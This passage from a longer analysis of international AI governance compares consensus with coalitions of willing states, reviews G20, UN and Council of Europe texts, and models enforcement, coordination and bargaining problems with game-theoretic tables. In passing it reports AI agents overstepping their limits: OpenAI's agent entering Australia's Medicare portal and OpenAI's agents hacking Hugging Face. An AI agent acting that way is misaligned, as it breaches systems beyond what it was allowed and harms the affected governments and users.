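The strongest argument for consensus is legitimacy. A government that could have blocked a rule finds it hard to claim that others imposed it. Countries without frontier AI companies have the most to gain from consensus, since a smaller meeting might not invite them.

Consensus texts also spread a common vocabulary. In 2019, the G20 endorsed AI principles taken from the OECD. The OECD's definition of an AI system, which it revised in 2023, served as a model for the definitions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty. Regulators who share a definition can debate duties without first having to agree on which products those duties cover.

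Supporters also expect governments to comply more willingly with rules they have accepted. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states usually keep their treaties. In their view, most violations come from unclear wording or limited capacity, so clearer rules and technical help work better than penalties.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom doubted that high compliance was such good news, because states may comply as a result of choosing treaties that require little of them. Similarly, if nobody on a road drives faster than 120 kilometres an hour, every driver will obey a speed limit of 200, but the limit won't prevent any accidents.

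They therefore looked at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits but also a larger temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. A developer gains little by breaking a rule that only requires it to publish a summary of its tests, but it could gain a great deal by breaking one that requires it to hold back a finished model for three months while its competitors release theirs.

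This means a good compliance record can't show whether an agreement changed anyone's behaviour. Almost every AI declaration since 2023 has this problem. Shallow agreements can still be useful, since they may lead to deeper ones.

### Hold-outs and hidden power

One government can stop a body that works by consensus from reaching a decision. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996, and India blocked the final text of that one. Its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. In February 2024, India and a few other countries blocked the addition of an investment agreement to the WTO's rules, although more than 120 WTO members supported it and it would have bound only those that joined.

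Yet most small countries hardly ever use their vetoes against large ones. Richard Steinberg explained why in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), a study of bargaining in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The rules treated all members as equals, but the United States and the European Community could threaten to leave and offer access to their markets through other agreements.

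The Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO, produced a package that passed by consensus even though many developing countries disliked parts of it, especially its rules on patents. Countries had to accept the whole package to join the WTO, and the United States and the European Community planned to leave the old GATT and join the new organisation. A country that refused the patent rules would therefore have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

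Steinberg thought the consensus rule had real effects. Weaker countries could use it to influence the agenda at the start of a round, when powerful countries had less reason to threaten them. It also helped powerful countries learn what others would accept, and it gave the result a legitimacy that an openly weighted vote would have lacked. Power mattered most at the end, when negotiators settled the terms.

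AI gives similar power to the states that host frontier AI developers. They can influence who buys advanced chips and who gets early access to new models. A country that depends on American models for its hospitals and banks may keep quiet about a text it considers too weak, and its silence would look the same as agreement in the public record.

### Seven states and a testing rule

An example shows when a weak rule for everyone is better than a strict rule for a few. In this example, seven states are negotiating a testing rule whose strictness can range from 0 to 10. At level 2, developers publish a short account of their own tests. At level 6, an independent laboratory tests every frontier model before release. The strictest levels the states would each accept are 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

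Consensus yields a rule of 2, because the first state would object to anything stricter. The alternative is a club agreement among a limited group of willing states, which others may be allowed to join later. A club at level 6 would have four members. Suppose the reluctant state hosts 80% of frontier development, the four club members host 12%, and the two remaining states 8%. One can then multiply each rule's strictness by the share of development it covers.

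| Arrangement | Calculation | Strictness weighted by development |
|---|---|---|
| Universal rule at level 2 | 2 × 100% | 2.00 |
| Club at level 6, no rule elsewhere | 6 × 12% | 0.72 |
| Club at 6, joined by the states at 4 and 5 | 6 × 20% | 1.20 |
| Universal rule at 2 and a club at 6 | (2 × 88%) + (6 × 12%) | 2.48 |
| Club at 6, followed by half of the reluctant state's developers | 6 × 52% | 3.12 |
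| Club at 6, joined by the reluctant state | 6 × 92% | 5.52 |

The weak universal rule scores 2, while the club scores 0.72. Adding the two middling states would raise the club's score only to 1.2, because they account for little development. The club would have to cover more than a third of all development to score higher than the universal rule.

Market access could achieve that. If the club banned the sale of untested models in its market, developers in the reluctant state might test theirs to keep their customers there. About 27% of that state's development would have to follow the club's rule for the club to match the universal rule. This would be plausible if the club were a large market and developers sold the same model everywhere, but less so if they could cheaply make a separate version for the club.

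Later joining could also reverse the result. If the chance that the reluctant state would eventually join the club at level 6 were above 27%, the club's expected score at that date would be higher than 2. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states can reach deeper agreements by starting with the most committed and admitting others over time, because the reluctant ones aren't there to weaken the original terms. But until the reluctant states join, most development has no rule at all.

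A more basic weakness is that the calculation counts everything developers do under a rule as its effect, including what they would have done anyway. If every developer already published an account of its tests, the universal rule would have no depth. The club would raise 12% of development from 2 to 6, a gain of 0.48, making it the better choice. This is close to the real situation. California law already requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so a declaration that called only for publication would change little at OpenAI or Anthropic.

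Protection also may not increase steadily as rules get stricter. The score of 2 would be misleading if only independent tests reliably detect dangerous models, because the universal rule would then detect none, while the club would at least check its own members' models.

The universal rule and the club can also coexist, and having both is better than having either alone. Negotiators have to choose only if pursuing one undermines the other. That could happen if the reluctant state refused to sign anything while a club was forming, or if willing states lost interest in the club once everybody had signed the universal rule.

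### What governments have accepted by consensus

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which both frontier host states endorsed, comes close to the lowest score in the example. Its text contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never mentions "safety" (AI Impact Summit, 2026). In six places the participants only "take note" of an initiative, which in diplomatic language falls short of support. The section on "secure and trusted AI" has no requirement to test a model or report an incident.

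The summit hardly changed the text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to member states on 10 February, is almost word for word the version that participants adopted. More countries joined after the summit, and the Indian government magazine New India Samachar counted 91 endorsers in March in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). These countries could join without any renegotiation because endorsing the declaration created no duties.

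G20 innovation ministers adopted a more detailed text on 2 September 2026 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. They encouraged better measurement of AI and access to secure and trustworthy models, but wrote that consumers would determine which models best met their needs. The text does not require anyone to test frontier models, disclose what the models can do, or report incidents.

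The outcome resembles the position of the host, the United States. Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reported that the United States had pressed members to avoid new AI rules. Alongside the statement, ministers adopted the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which aim to apply existing rules for each sector and reserve new regulation for gaps. Kratsios had argued for the same approach in New Delhi. The resemblance fits Steinberg's account, since a host drafts the text and runs the meeting, but it is only weak evidence of pressure. Many G20 governments want investment in AI and may simply have liked the principles.

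Governments with opposite plans could also accept those principles without contradicting themselves. A country that wanted no new law could cite the preference for existing rules, while one that wanted tests before release could argue that those rules left a gap for general models. France, Britain, Canada and Japan, all G20 members, signed the more demanding Paris Declaration two months later.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called consensus in the G20 "no small feat" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). A meeting of G20 finance ministers elsewhere in North Carolina the same week supports that. China objected to parts of the ministers' text about trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). The Block's *G20 finance leaders vow to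 establish 'clear pathways' for digital assets innovation* (2026) reported that the finance text came out as a chair's statement.

China was therefore willing to block wording that threatened its economic interests, yet it accepted an AI text that largely followed American preferences. One comparison can't prove much, but it suggests that G20 consensus on AI came easily because the text required nothing of any member, and that a dispute over money can break consensus among governments that have set aside their other differences.

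### Voting at the UN and exemptions at the Council of Europe

The UN offers a way to avoid a veto. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence on non-military AI, and the Assembly asked them to make their findings relevant to policy without recommending specific policies. Governments meet for talks at the Dialogue, and its co-chairs write a summary, so governments don't have to agree on an outcome.

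Even these modest terms led to a dispute. When the Assembly had to appoint the experts in February 2026, the United States objected that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. That objection would have blocked a decision by consensus, but the Assembly voted instead and approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

Because a vote was possible, one powerful state could not prevent the panel's work. But a vote could not make that state, the largest host state, cooperate, and scientists who study frontier models need information from its companies. A majority also can't create a testing regime for that state's laboratories.

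The Council of Europe convention's negotiators limited its scope to produce a binding treaty that the United States and other countries outside Europe were willing to sign. Governments must apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government may apply the treaty's obligations directly or address the risks in some other way.

The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of the treaty would probably not apply to a private American company testing a frontier model in its own laboratory. That matters for safety because some of the worst incidents of 2026 began during internal testing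 and research.

Even with these exemptions, governments have been slow to bring the treaty into force. It needs ratification by five parties, including at least three Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026, and it had announced the EU's ratification a month earlier. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed Albania's signature but still gave no date for the treaty to take effect for the EU.

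The slow ratification is hard to attribute to a clash of values, since most of the signatories are European democracies that already accept the European Convention on Human Rights. Parliaments may have been busy, or governments may have seen little benefit in a treaty that barely adds to EU law. A treaty can be legally binding and still be shallow, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms.

### China's objection to small groups

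China has opposed rule-making by small groups since before the Bletchley summit. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 rejected "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' development of AI. At Chapel Hill, its vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called for a governance system based on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel for setting standards, according to *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a report by the Shanghai business news outlet Yicai (第一财经).

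The objection is partly about fairness. A few rich countries would write the rules, and everyone else would later have to follow them because companies must comply to sell in those countries. China also suspects that a group calling itself a safety club would use its rules to hold back Chinese companies, much as the United States has used export controls on advanced chips.

China has some historical reason for suspicion, because a club of states can stay closed to the state its rules most affect. Seven Western-aligned countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles, and it has since grown to 35 members. China applied to join in 2004, but the members did not admit it, citing concerns about its exports.

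China also has an interest in the procedure it recommends, because consensus would give it a veto and many developing countries in the UN have close economic ties with it. China does not always insist on universal participation. For example, it agreed to set up its AI incident channel with the United States alone.

Supporters of small groups can answer the complaint about fairness by proposing that any state be allowed to join on published terms. Those terms should concern what a country's developers do, so that a Chinese laboratory could pass the same test as a French one. A club that only requires its members to test their own models also doesn't obstruct anyone else. This reply is weaker if the club bars untested foreign products. Restricting market access could make a small club effective in the seven-state example, but it would also bind countries that had no part in writing the rule.

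Waiting for every country to agree also harms countries outside the negotiations. The Australian government had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent that entered the country's Medicare portal. If a club of countries had made OpenAI monitor its agents more closely, Australia would have benefited without being a member. A fair assessment has to consider both the people harmed while negotiations continue and the governments excluded from them.

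### The Manchester Compact

Britain will soon have to choose between consensus and a smaller coalition. It holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and will host the leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). Prime Minister Burnham wants them to adopt a Manchester Compact on AI, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

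Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article about a Politico report, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing". The obstacles it lists include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. Stanciuc reported that Burnham had earlier presented Britain as an honest broker. That is a different role, because a broker needs the trust of both Washington and Beijing, while the leader of a coalition may have to go ahead without them.

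*How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. The seven-state example supports this, because a text without either host state would reach few frontier developers directly. Two months earlier, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had urged Britain to help middle powers cooperate. The two recommendations are compatible if the middle powers first agree on a text and then use it to bargain with the host states, but they conflict if Washington or Beijing sees the first step as ganging up on it.

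A coalition could build on the G20 countries that signed the Paris Declaration or the Call for Control. Britain has some direct influence over frontier development because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris text, so a coalition's practical reach could exceed its members' share of development. However, the companies could withdraw their promises if keeping them became expensive.

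G20 members have already worked in a smaller group on trade. After trade ministers met in Milwaukee in the autumn of 2026, 14 countries and the EU issued the *Joint Ministerial Statement on Addressing Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (USTR, 2026), which criticised countries that produce far more than the market demands. The United States and India signed, but China did not. The United States accepted a partial coalition when it set the agenda, so it can't easily object to the format when Britain uses it for AI.

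Britain could combine the two methods. The whole G20 could accept a short text on human control and on warning one another about serious incidents, and willing members could sign a second part with tests, deadlines and independent evaluators. Washington's incident channel with China suggests the first part is achievable. Agreeing on who receives the evaluators' findings would be much harder.

The British government has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law of its own, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Its reasoning is understandable, because a British law alone might drive investment away without changing what American companies do. But the choice makes a failure to agree more harmful, because a hold-out in the G20 can also delay rules inside Britain.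 It also weakens Britain's negotiating position, since a government with a law in force could offer other countries a working model and a market that already required compliance.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress might become politically feasible only after a crisis. The incidents of that summer partly tested this claim. Within five months governments had produced the Call for Control, the US–China channel and the Paris Declaration, far more than in the same period a year earlier, but they had not agreed on any binding rule for frontier models. The harm may have been too small to count as a crisis.

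The wording adopted in Manchester will be a better measure of what consensus has achieved than the number of signatures. If all G20 members promise to tell an affected government about a serious incident within a fixed number of days, consensus will have produced a demanding rule, one that would have helped Australia. If they only affirm the importance of human control, Britain will have achieved no more than New Delhi did, and with a smaller group. If the text is strong but the United States and China do not sign it, the coalition would have to rely on its markets and on the companies' own promises.

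## Why states that would all gain can still fail to agree

The talks on the Manchester Compact could fail even if every G20 government would be better off with a rule than without one. Governments have an enforcement problem if each gains by breaking a rule while the others keep it, and a coordination problem if all would keep a common rule but disagree about which one to adopt. Inspectors can help when governments fear cheating, but they can do little when governments can't agree on a text.

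The examples below use invented numbers to show how each problem works. Higher numbers are better for the bloc that receives them.

### The enforcement problem

Suppose two blocs, each with frontier AI developers, agree to hold back every new model for three months of safety tests. Either bloc could secretly let its own companies release early. Each cell of the table lists Bloc 1's result first.

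| | Bloc 2 keeps the rule | Bloc 2 breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1 keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bloc 1 breaks the rule** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bloc 2 keeps the rule, Bloc 1 gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. If Bloc 2 breaks the rule, Bloc 1 gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Bloc 1 therefore does better by breaking the rule whatever Bloc 2 does, and Bloc 2 can reason the same way. Both break the rule and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it.

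Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Companies can face much the same problem, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that responsible development may depend on solving it. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Tallberg, Erman and colleagues warned of a regulatory race to the bottom among states, because looser rules might give a state a competitive edge. They concluded that a level playing field could be in everyone's interest.

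Cheating is less attractive when the blocs expect to deal with each other for years. Suppose they receive these payoffs every year, and each will permanently stop testing once it catches the other cheating. A bloc that cheats gains an extra 1 a year until the other notices, then loses 2 a year forever. Whether it gains overall depends on its discount rate, which is how much less it values a benefit due in a year than the same benefit today. At a discount rate of about a tenth (10%), the bloc would gain overall from cheating only if the cheating stayed hidden for about 11 years.

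But this assumes that retaliation would still hurt the cheater. If a secret head start let the cheater go on earning 4 a year whatever its rival did later, the threat to stop testing would not deter it. Chatham House describes the main prize in the competition between the United States and China as AI so capable that it would bring a strategic advantage no rival could match. Nobody knows whether a short lead would bring such an advantage, but a government that thought so might still break the rule.

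### The coordination problem

Now suppose the blocs want a common evaluation standard, but Bloc 1's laboratories already use standard A and Bloc 2's use standard B. If the blocs choose different standards, companies have to test every model twice and neither government can rely on the other's results.

| | Bloc 2 adopts A | Bloc 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bloc 1 adopts A** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bloc 1 adopts B** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

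Once both blocs use A, Bloc 2 has no reason to cheat, because switching back to B alone would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0. But if the blocs had to choose at the same moment without talking, each might gamble on its own standard. In the equilibrium where neither can gain by changing its odds, each picks its own standard two times out of three. They then choose different standards in five cases out of nine and average 1.33 each, less than the 2 that either could get if they agreed on the other's standard.

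A fire in Baltimore in the early 1900s shows how much harm a lack of coordination can do. Fire crews arrived from Washington, Philadelphia and New York, but most could only stand by because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, use the case to explain why product standards matter for safety. No city had gained from having different connectors, but each had bought its own.

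Different reasons for preferring a standard can produce the same payoffs. Bloc 1 might dislike B because retraining its testers would be expensive, or because B includes a test for political persuasion that the bloc considers censorship. Bargaining theory can therefore show how a difference in preferences delays agreement, but not whether the difference comes from money or values.

### Power and the choice of rule

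The political scientist Stephen Krasner thought his colleagues had paid too much attention to institutions and information and too little to power. In *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991), he examined broadcasting, the allocation of radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing, such as observing other countries from satellites. An arrangement is on the Pareto frontier if no change can make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. In the table above, both common standards are on the frontier.

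Krasner found that states in communications mainly disputed which point on the frontier to choose, and that relative power largely decided the outcome. In broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, there was no common regime and the stronger states did as they pleased. Where power was more even and states needed one another's cooperation, they made common rules. These rules caused little conflict at first, but new technologies changed what states wanted and how much power they had. Conflict then grew over frequencies from the 1970s and over telecommunications from the 1980s.

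He described several ways to use power in such a game. A strong state may decide who takes part, or it may move first. If Bloc 1 commits irreversibly to A, Bloc 2 gets 2 if it also adopts A and 0 if it doesn't. A strong state may also change the payoffs with a threat on another subject. Suppose Bloc 1 would stop selling advanced chips to Bloc 2 if Bloc 2 adopted B, and this would reduce Bloc 2's payoff by 3. A common standard B would then be worth only 1 to Bloc 2, so it would prefer A.

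Krasner's argument suggests that a frontier host state will tend to get either the AI rule it prefers or no common rule. The text that G20 ministers adopted in North Carolina fits this because it resembled the American position. But one can explain almost any outcome by saying that the winner must have been powerful, so a fair test has to measure power before the negotiation starts.

### Why a lasting agreement may take longer

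As James Fearon (1998) pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, states usually have a coordination problem before they have an enforcement problem, because they must choose one of many possible agreements before they can enforce it. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, since each then has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon accepted this, but noticed that expecting a long relationship also makes bargaining harder, because the longer an agreement will last, the more a state can gain by holding out for better terms.

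He treated the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede. Suppose a common standard is worth H a year to the bloc that gets its way and L a year to the bloc that concedes. Neither gets anything until one concedes, and both discount future gains at a rate of r.

A bloc that holds out for one more day gives up a day's worth of L, which it could have had by conceding. In return, it has a chance that its rival will concede that day, which would make it better off by H − L every year from then on. A permanent income is worth its yearly amount divided by the discount rate r, so the rival's concession would be worth (H − L)/r.

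A bloc would always wait if its rival were likely enough to concede, and would give in at once if the rival were too unlikely to do so. A standoff with an uncertain end can therefore last only if what a bloc loses by waiting equals what it expects to gain. This requires the rival's yearly rate of conceding, multiplied by (H − L)/r, to equal L, so the rate is rL/(H − L). Because both blocs concede at this rate and either can end the standoff, it ends at twice the rate, and the expected delay is (H − L)/(2rL).

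| H (winner, per year) | L (side that concedes, per year) | Discount rate | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 10% | 5 years |
| 3.2 | 2.8 | 10% | about 0.7 years |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 year |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 10 years |

In every row, a common standard is worth a total of 6 a year to the blocs. They take five years on average to agree when they divide this 4 to 2, but less than nine months when the division is nearly equal.

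On average, the blocs lose as much by waiting as they are fighting over. In the top row, a bloc that conceded on the first day would get 2 a year, worth 20 today. Since holding out is on average as good as conceding, a bloc that holds out can also expect 20. The two blocs would have had 60 between them if they had agreed at once, but they can expect only 40.

The formula has limits. Fearon showed that a standoff may also end immediately if both sides expect the same one to yield. The formula also allows only two agreements, while real negotiators can usually propose compromises.

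Fast AI progress could raise or lower the effective discount rate, depending on what governments are negotiating. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* reports that standards bodies often take 18 to 36 months to publish a standard, which the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency behind the report, considers too slow for AI agents. If a test will be out of date in two years, governments should care less about winning the argument over it. This has much the same effect as a higher discount rate, which cuts the expected delay in the table from five years to one. But a permanent inspectorate would also have authority over later and more powerful models, so governments would expect its rules to matter for decades and would have good reason to hold out for better terms.

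Fast progress may also widen the gap between H and L. As AI companies earn more, a government gains more from a rule that suits its own companies. In the bottom row of the table, the winner gets 5.5 and the other side only 0.5. Even with the high discount rate, the expected delay is ten years. Faster progress therefore seems likely to make agreement easier on short-lived technical rules and harder on institutions that would govern future models.

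Serious incidents shorten the delay because they make going without a rule more harmful. If each bloc in the top row also lost 2 a year to incidents until they agreed, the expected delay would fall from 5 years to 2.5. The United States and China announced their incident channel about two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which is consistent with this effect. The timing could also have other causes, such as the two governments' summit diplomacy that autumn.

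The side that suffers less without an agreement can hold out longer. In larger negotiations, though, a state that holds out risks the others making a deal without it. Fearon noted that this risk matters mainly for states the others can do without. An agreement on frontier testing could go ahead without Australia, but it would lose much of its value without the United States or China.

### What negotiations leave out

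Fearon reviewed studies of trade, arms control and finance and found that negotiators usually had more trouble deciding who would back down than preventing cheating. This seems to support Krasner, but studies of serious negotiations will tend to miss the worst enforcement problems, because governments have little reason to bargain hard over a deal they don't expect anyone to keep. They may avoid the subject or sign something vague instead.

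Another possible explanation for the weak AI declarations since 2023 is that governments argued so little about the terms because they thought nobody could enforce them. Chatham House writes that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If this is the main obstacle, then once inspectors can check a model without seeing its weights, texts would probably become more specific and governments would probably argue more, since the terms would matter. Satellites similarly let each superpower count the other's missiles during the Cold War without sending inspectors.

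### Relative gains

A government may refuse a deal that would make it richer because the deal would enrich a rival more. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that this fear of relative gains severely limits cooperation, since no world government protects the state that falls behind. Suppose two blocs each have an economy of 100, and an agreement would raise Bloc 1 to 110 and Bloc 2 to 104. Bloc 2 would gain 4 but fall 6 behind. It would refuse if it considered each point of that gap more than two-thirds as bad as losing a point of its own.

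Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this fear matters much less when there are many states. A government that stays out of an agreement falls behind the states that join, so worrying about relative position may give it a reason to sign. Robert Powell argued in the same year that the fear depends on whether a state can turn its gains into a military threat. If war would be too damaging to be a realistic option, states can cooperate even when one gains more.

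Fearon added that the blocs could often divide the gains differently. If Bloc 1 transferred 3 to Bloc 2, both would end up with 107. Relative gains therefore block a deal only if something prevents such a division and the side that pulls ahead can't credibly promise not to exploit its lead. He found little evidence of this in Grieco's case, trade talks between the United States and Europe, where neither side seemed to fear military threats or economic extortion by the other.

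The fear is more plausible between the United States and China. They are the two main rivals at the frontier of AI, and a model that finds weaknesses in software can help an army as well as a business. Each might reject a testing agreement if the other could learn from it how to build better models. They could still agree on measures that give neither side much of a lead, such as a channel for warning each other about incidents. The fear is a poor explanation for disagreements between the United States and Norway, which are military allies.

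### The advantage of writing the first draft

In *Setting International Standards*, Mattli and Büthe (2003) saw international standard-setting as closer to the game with standards A and B than to a search for the best technical answer, as some sociologists have described it, even though engineers may seem less likely than diplomats to fight over national advantage. They argued that a country's own institutions influence whether its companies get to move first.

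Moving first matters because ISO and IEC committees settle a standard's scope and basic principles early and the details later. They don't return to an earlier stage unless members reject the draft outright, and they can overrule an objection made without a technical reason. A company that joins at the final vote can therefore change very little.

Büthe and Mattli tested their argument in 2001 and 2002 with a survey of companies in five industries, including chemicals, steel and medical devices. They received 1,385 responses from standards managers and experts in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. Large majorities on both sides of the Atlantic expected standard-setting to become more international, but 93% of the European respondents thought standards should mainly be international, compared with 52% of the Americans. American companies also reported more often than European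 ones that the first draft of an international standard differed from what they already did. Companies on both sides rated early involvement as the most important reason for success.

Büthe and Mattli attributed this result to how standard-setting was organised domestically. European countries usually have one national standards body, which passes on news about international projects and forms a single national position. The United States had hundreds of competing standards organisations, which shared information mainly with their paying members. Power alone would not predict the result, since the United States and Europe were about equally strong in trade.

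The survey is 25 years old and did not cover software. In AI, the Americans seem to have learned to move early. The first joint guidance from the international evaluation network built mainly on a document from NIST, a single US federal agency. In the two-bloc example, this would be like Bloc 1 getting standard A into the first draft. Other members could still object, but they would have to explain what was technically wrong with the standard.

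Rivals can also try to win by taking their drafts to a friendlier organisation. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were helping to write facial recognition standards at the ITU, whose standards many developing countries adopt. ISO, the IEC and the ITU have since tried to coordinate their AI work, including at a summit in Seoul described in ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). If the three organisations avoid publishing competing standards, rivals will have less to gain from choosing the friendliest one.

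### Cooperation between engineers and between governments

The most direct evidence about AI standards comes from von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*. She found that technical experts from the United States and China readily worked together on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations, while governments in international organisations were much less willing to work together on ethical ones. She attributed the difference to the members involved, the issue under discussion and the kind of game being played, and described her evidence as preliminary.

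Values may be the harder obstacle, since ethical standards caused more trouble than technical ones, but engineers negotiated the technical standards and governments negotiated the ethical ones. Governments may have cooperated less because they disagreed about ethics, or because they care more than engineers do about national advantage. Separating these explanations would require studying governments negotiating a technical standard or engineers negotiating an ethical one.

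The evaluation network is close to a case of governments negotiating a technical standard. Its ten members agreed on detailed testing guidance, which suggests that government involvement alone doesn't prevent agreement and that the subject under negotiation affects whether governments agree. But China isn't in the network, so its members had less reason to compete. According to the ITU report, engineers in standards bodies find it hard to write rules on value-laden issues such as fairness that work across different legal systems. Both cases suggest that differences in values hinder agreement, but neither includes a negotiation between the American and Chinese governments over a test.

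### Could one side pay the other?

Economists would object that a side payment could settle the dispute over standards A and B. If a common standard is worth 6 a year in total, Bloc 1 could get its preferred standard and pay 1 a year to Bloc 2. Both would then have 3, and neither would have any reason to hold out. The payment could be money, computing power or access to models. In many theories, two sides that know each other's interests and can propose any division agree immediately.

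Side payments work best when both sides can measure the gains and transfer some of them, so they would suit a dispute about who pays for new testing laboratories. They work less well if each side hides how little it would accept. Bloc 2 might need only 0.5 a year but demand 2, and hold out to make its demand believable. Fearon showed that long standoffs remain possible in such cases even if the parties can split the gains however they like.

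Bloc 2 may also doubt a promise of future payment, because it would have to rebuild its laboratories around standard A immediately, while Bloc 1 could stop paying after the next election. Some benefits are also hard to divide, such as a military lead or the right to host the institution that inspects everyone else. And if Bloc 2 objects to a test as censorship, it may take an offer of money as an insult. Side payments therefore work better for disputes over gains than for disputes over values.

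### Could uncertainty help?

People can find it easier to agree on fair rules before they know how the rules will affect them. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this lack of knowledge a veil of uncertainty. If each bloc thought standards A and B were equally likely to suit its future developers, it would expect 3 a year from either and would have no reason to insist on one of them.

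Uncertainty can help governments agree only if it is about their own future positions. Uncertainty about what the other side would accept makes agreement harder, because it gives each side a reason to hold out and appear tough. AI involves both kinds. Nobody knows whether American or Chinese developers will lead in ten years, which might help the two governments accept rules that treat leaders and followers alike. But each government also has to guess how badly the other wants an agreement.

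Most other countries have little uncertainty about their position. Sierra Leone can be fairly sure it won't host a leading developer in the next few years, so it knows a rule protecting leading developers will mostly protect foreign ones. Where there is uncertainty, it disappears as companies invest. Governments will probably find it easier to agree on how to test a kind of system nobody has built yet than on a test that one country's model has already passed.

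### Which problem each rule poses

Almost every safety rule involves some bargaining and some temptation to cheat, but in very different proportions.

| Rule | Main problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common format for incident reports | Coordination, with little at stake | A government gains almost nothing from using a different form |
| Common test methods | Coordination, with more at stake | The side whose methods win has less to change |
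| Duty to warn other countries about incidents | Enforcement | Silence spares the developer and its home state embarrassment |
| Acceptance of each other's test results | Enforcement | A country can attract developers with lenient tests |
| Limits on development | Enforcement, after hard bargaining over the limit | A secret breach could bring a valuable lead |

Incident-reporting formats are the easiest of these rules to agree on. The OECD's framework already provides one, and a known option can solve a coordination problem because everyone expects others to choose it. But a common format doesn't make anyone report incidents, and a better one would not have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare breach any sooner.

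*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends separate, targeted agreements over a single broad one because the problems differ so much. Its main example is armed conflict, particularly autonomous weapons. Separate agreements might leave governments with less to argue about, but negotiating one subject at a time also gives them fewer ways to offset a loss on one with a gain on another.

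Limits on development are hard to agree on for both reasons. Suppose Bloc 1's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and Bloc 2's scores 80. If both blocs freeze development, Bloc 1 keeps its lead. If they set a common ceiling of 100, Bloc 2 can catch up while Bloc 1 waits. Both blocs might prefer either limit to an unrestricted race, but each has a strong reason to hold out for the one that favours it. Once they chose a limit, each would also need to know that the other wasn't secretly training a stronger model. That would require access to laboratories, the kind of access governments have so far been least willing to give.

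## Who captures the gains from AI: the disputes between governments

Real governments can't measure the gains from AI as precisely as the two blocs in the bargaining examples could, but they already argue over who may use the best models, who may tax the companies that sell them, who gets the computing power and skills to build AI, and who bears the costs of adjusting to it. These disputes could delay safety rules, but they could also give governments a reason to negotiate.

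### How uneven the gains are

The United States and China control 90% of the world's computing power, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in Osmonbekov (2026), *‘Making China the elephant in the room’*. The rest of the world, including Germany, Japan, India and all of Africa, has the other 10%. Nearly 80% of the AI companies started in G7 countries in 2025 were American.

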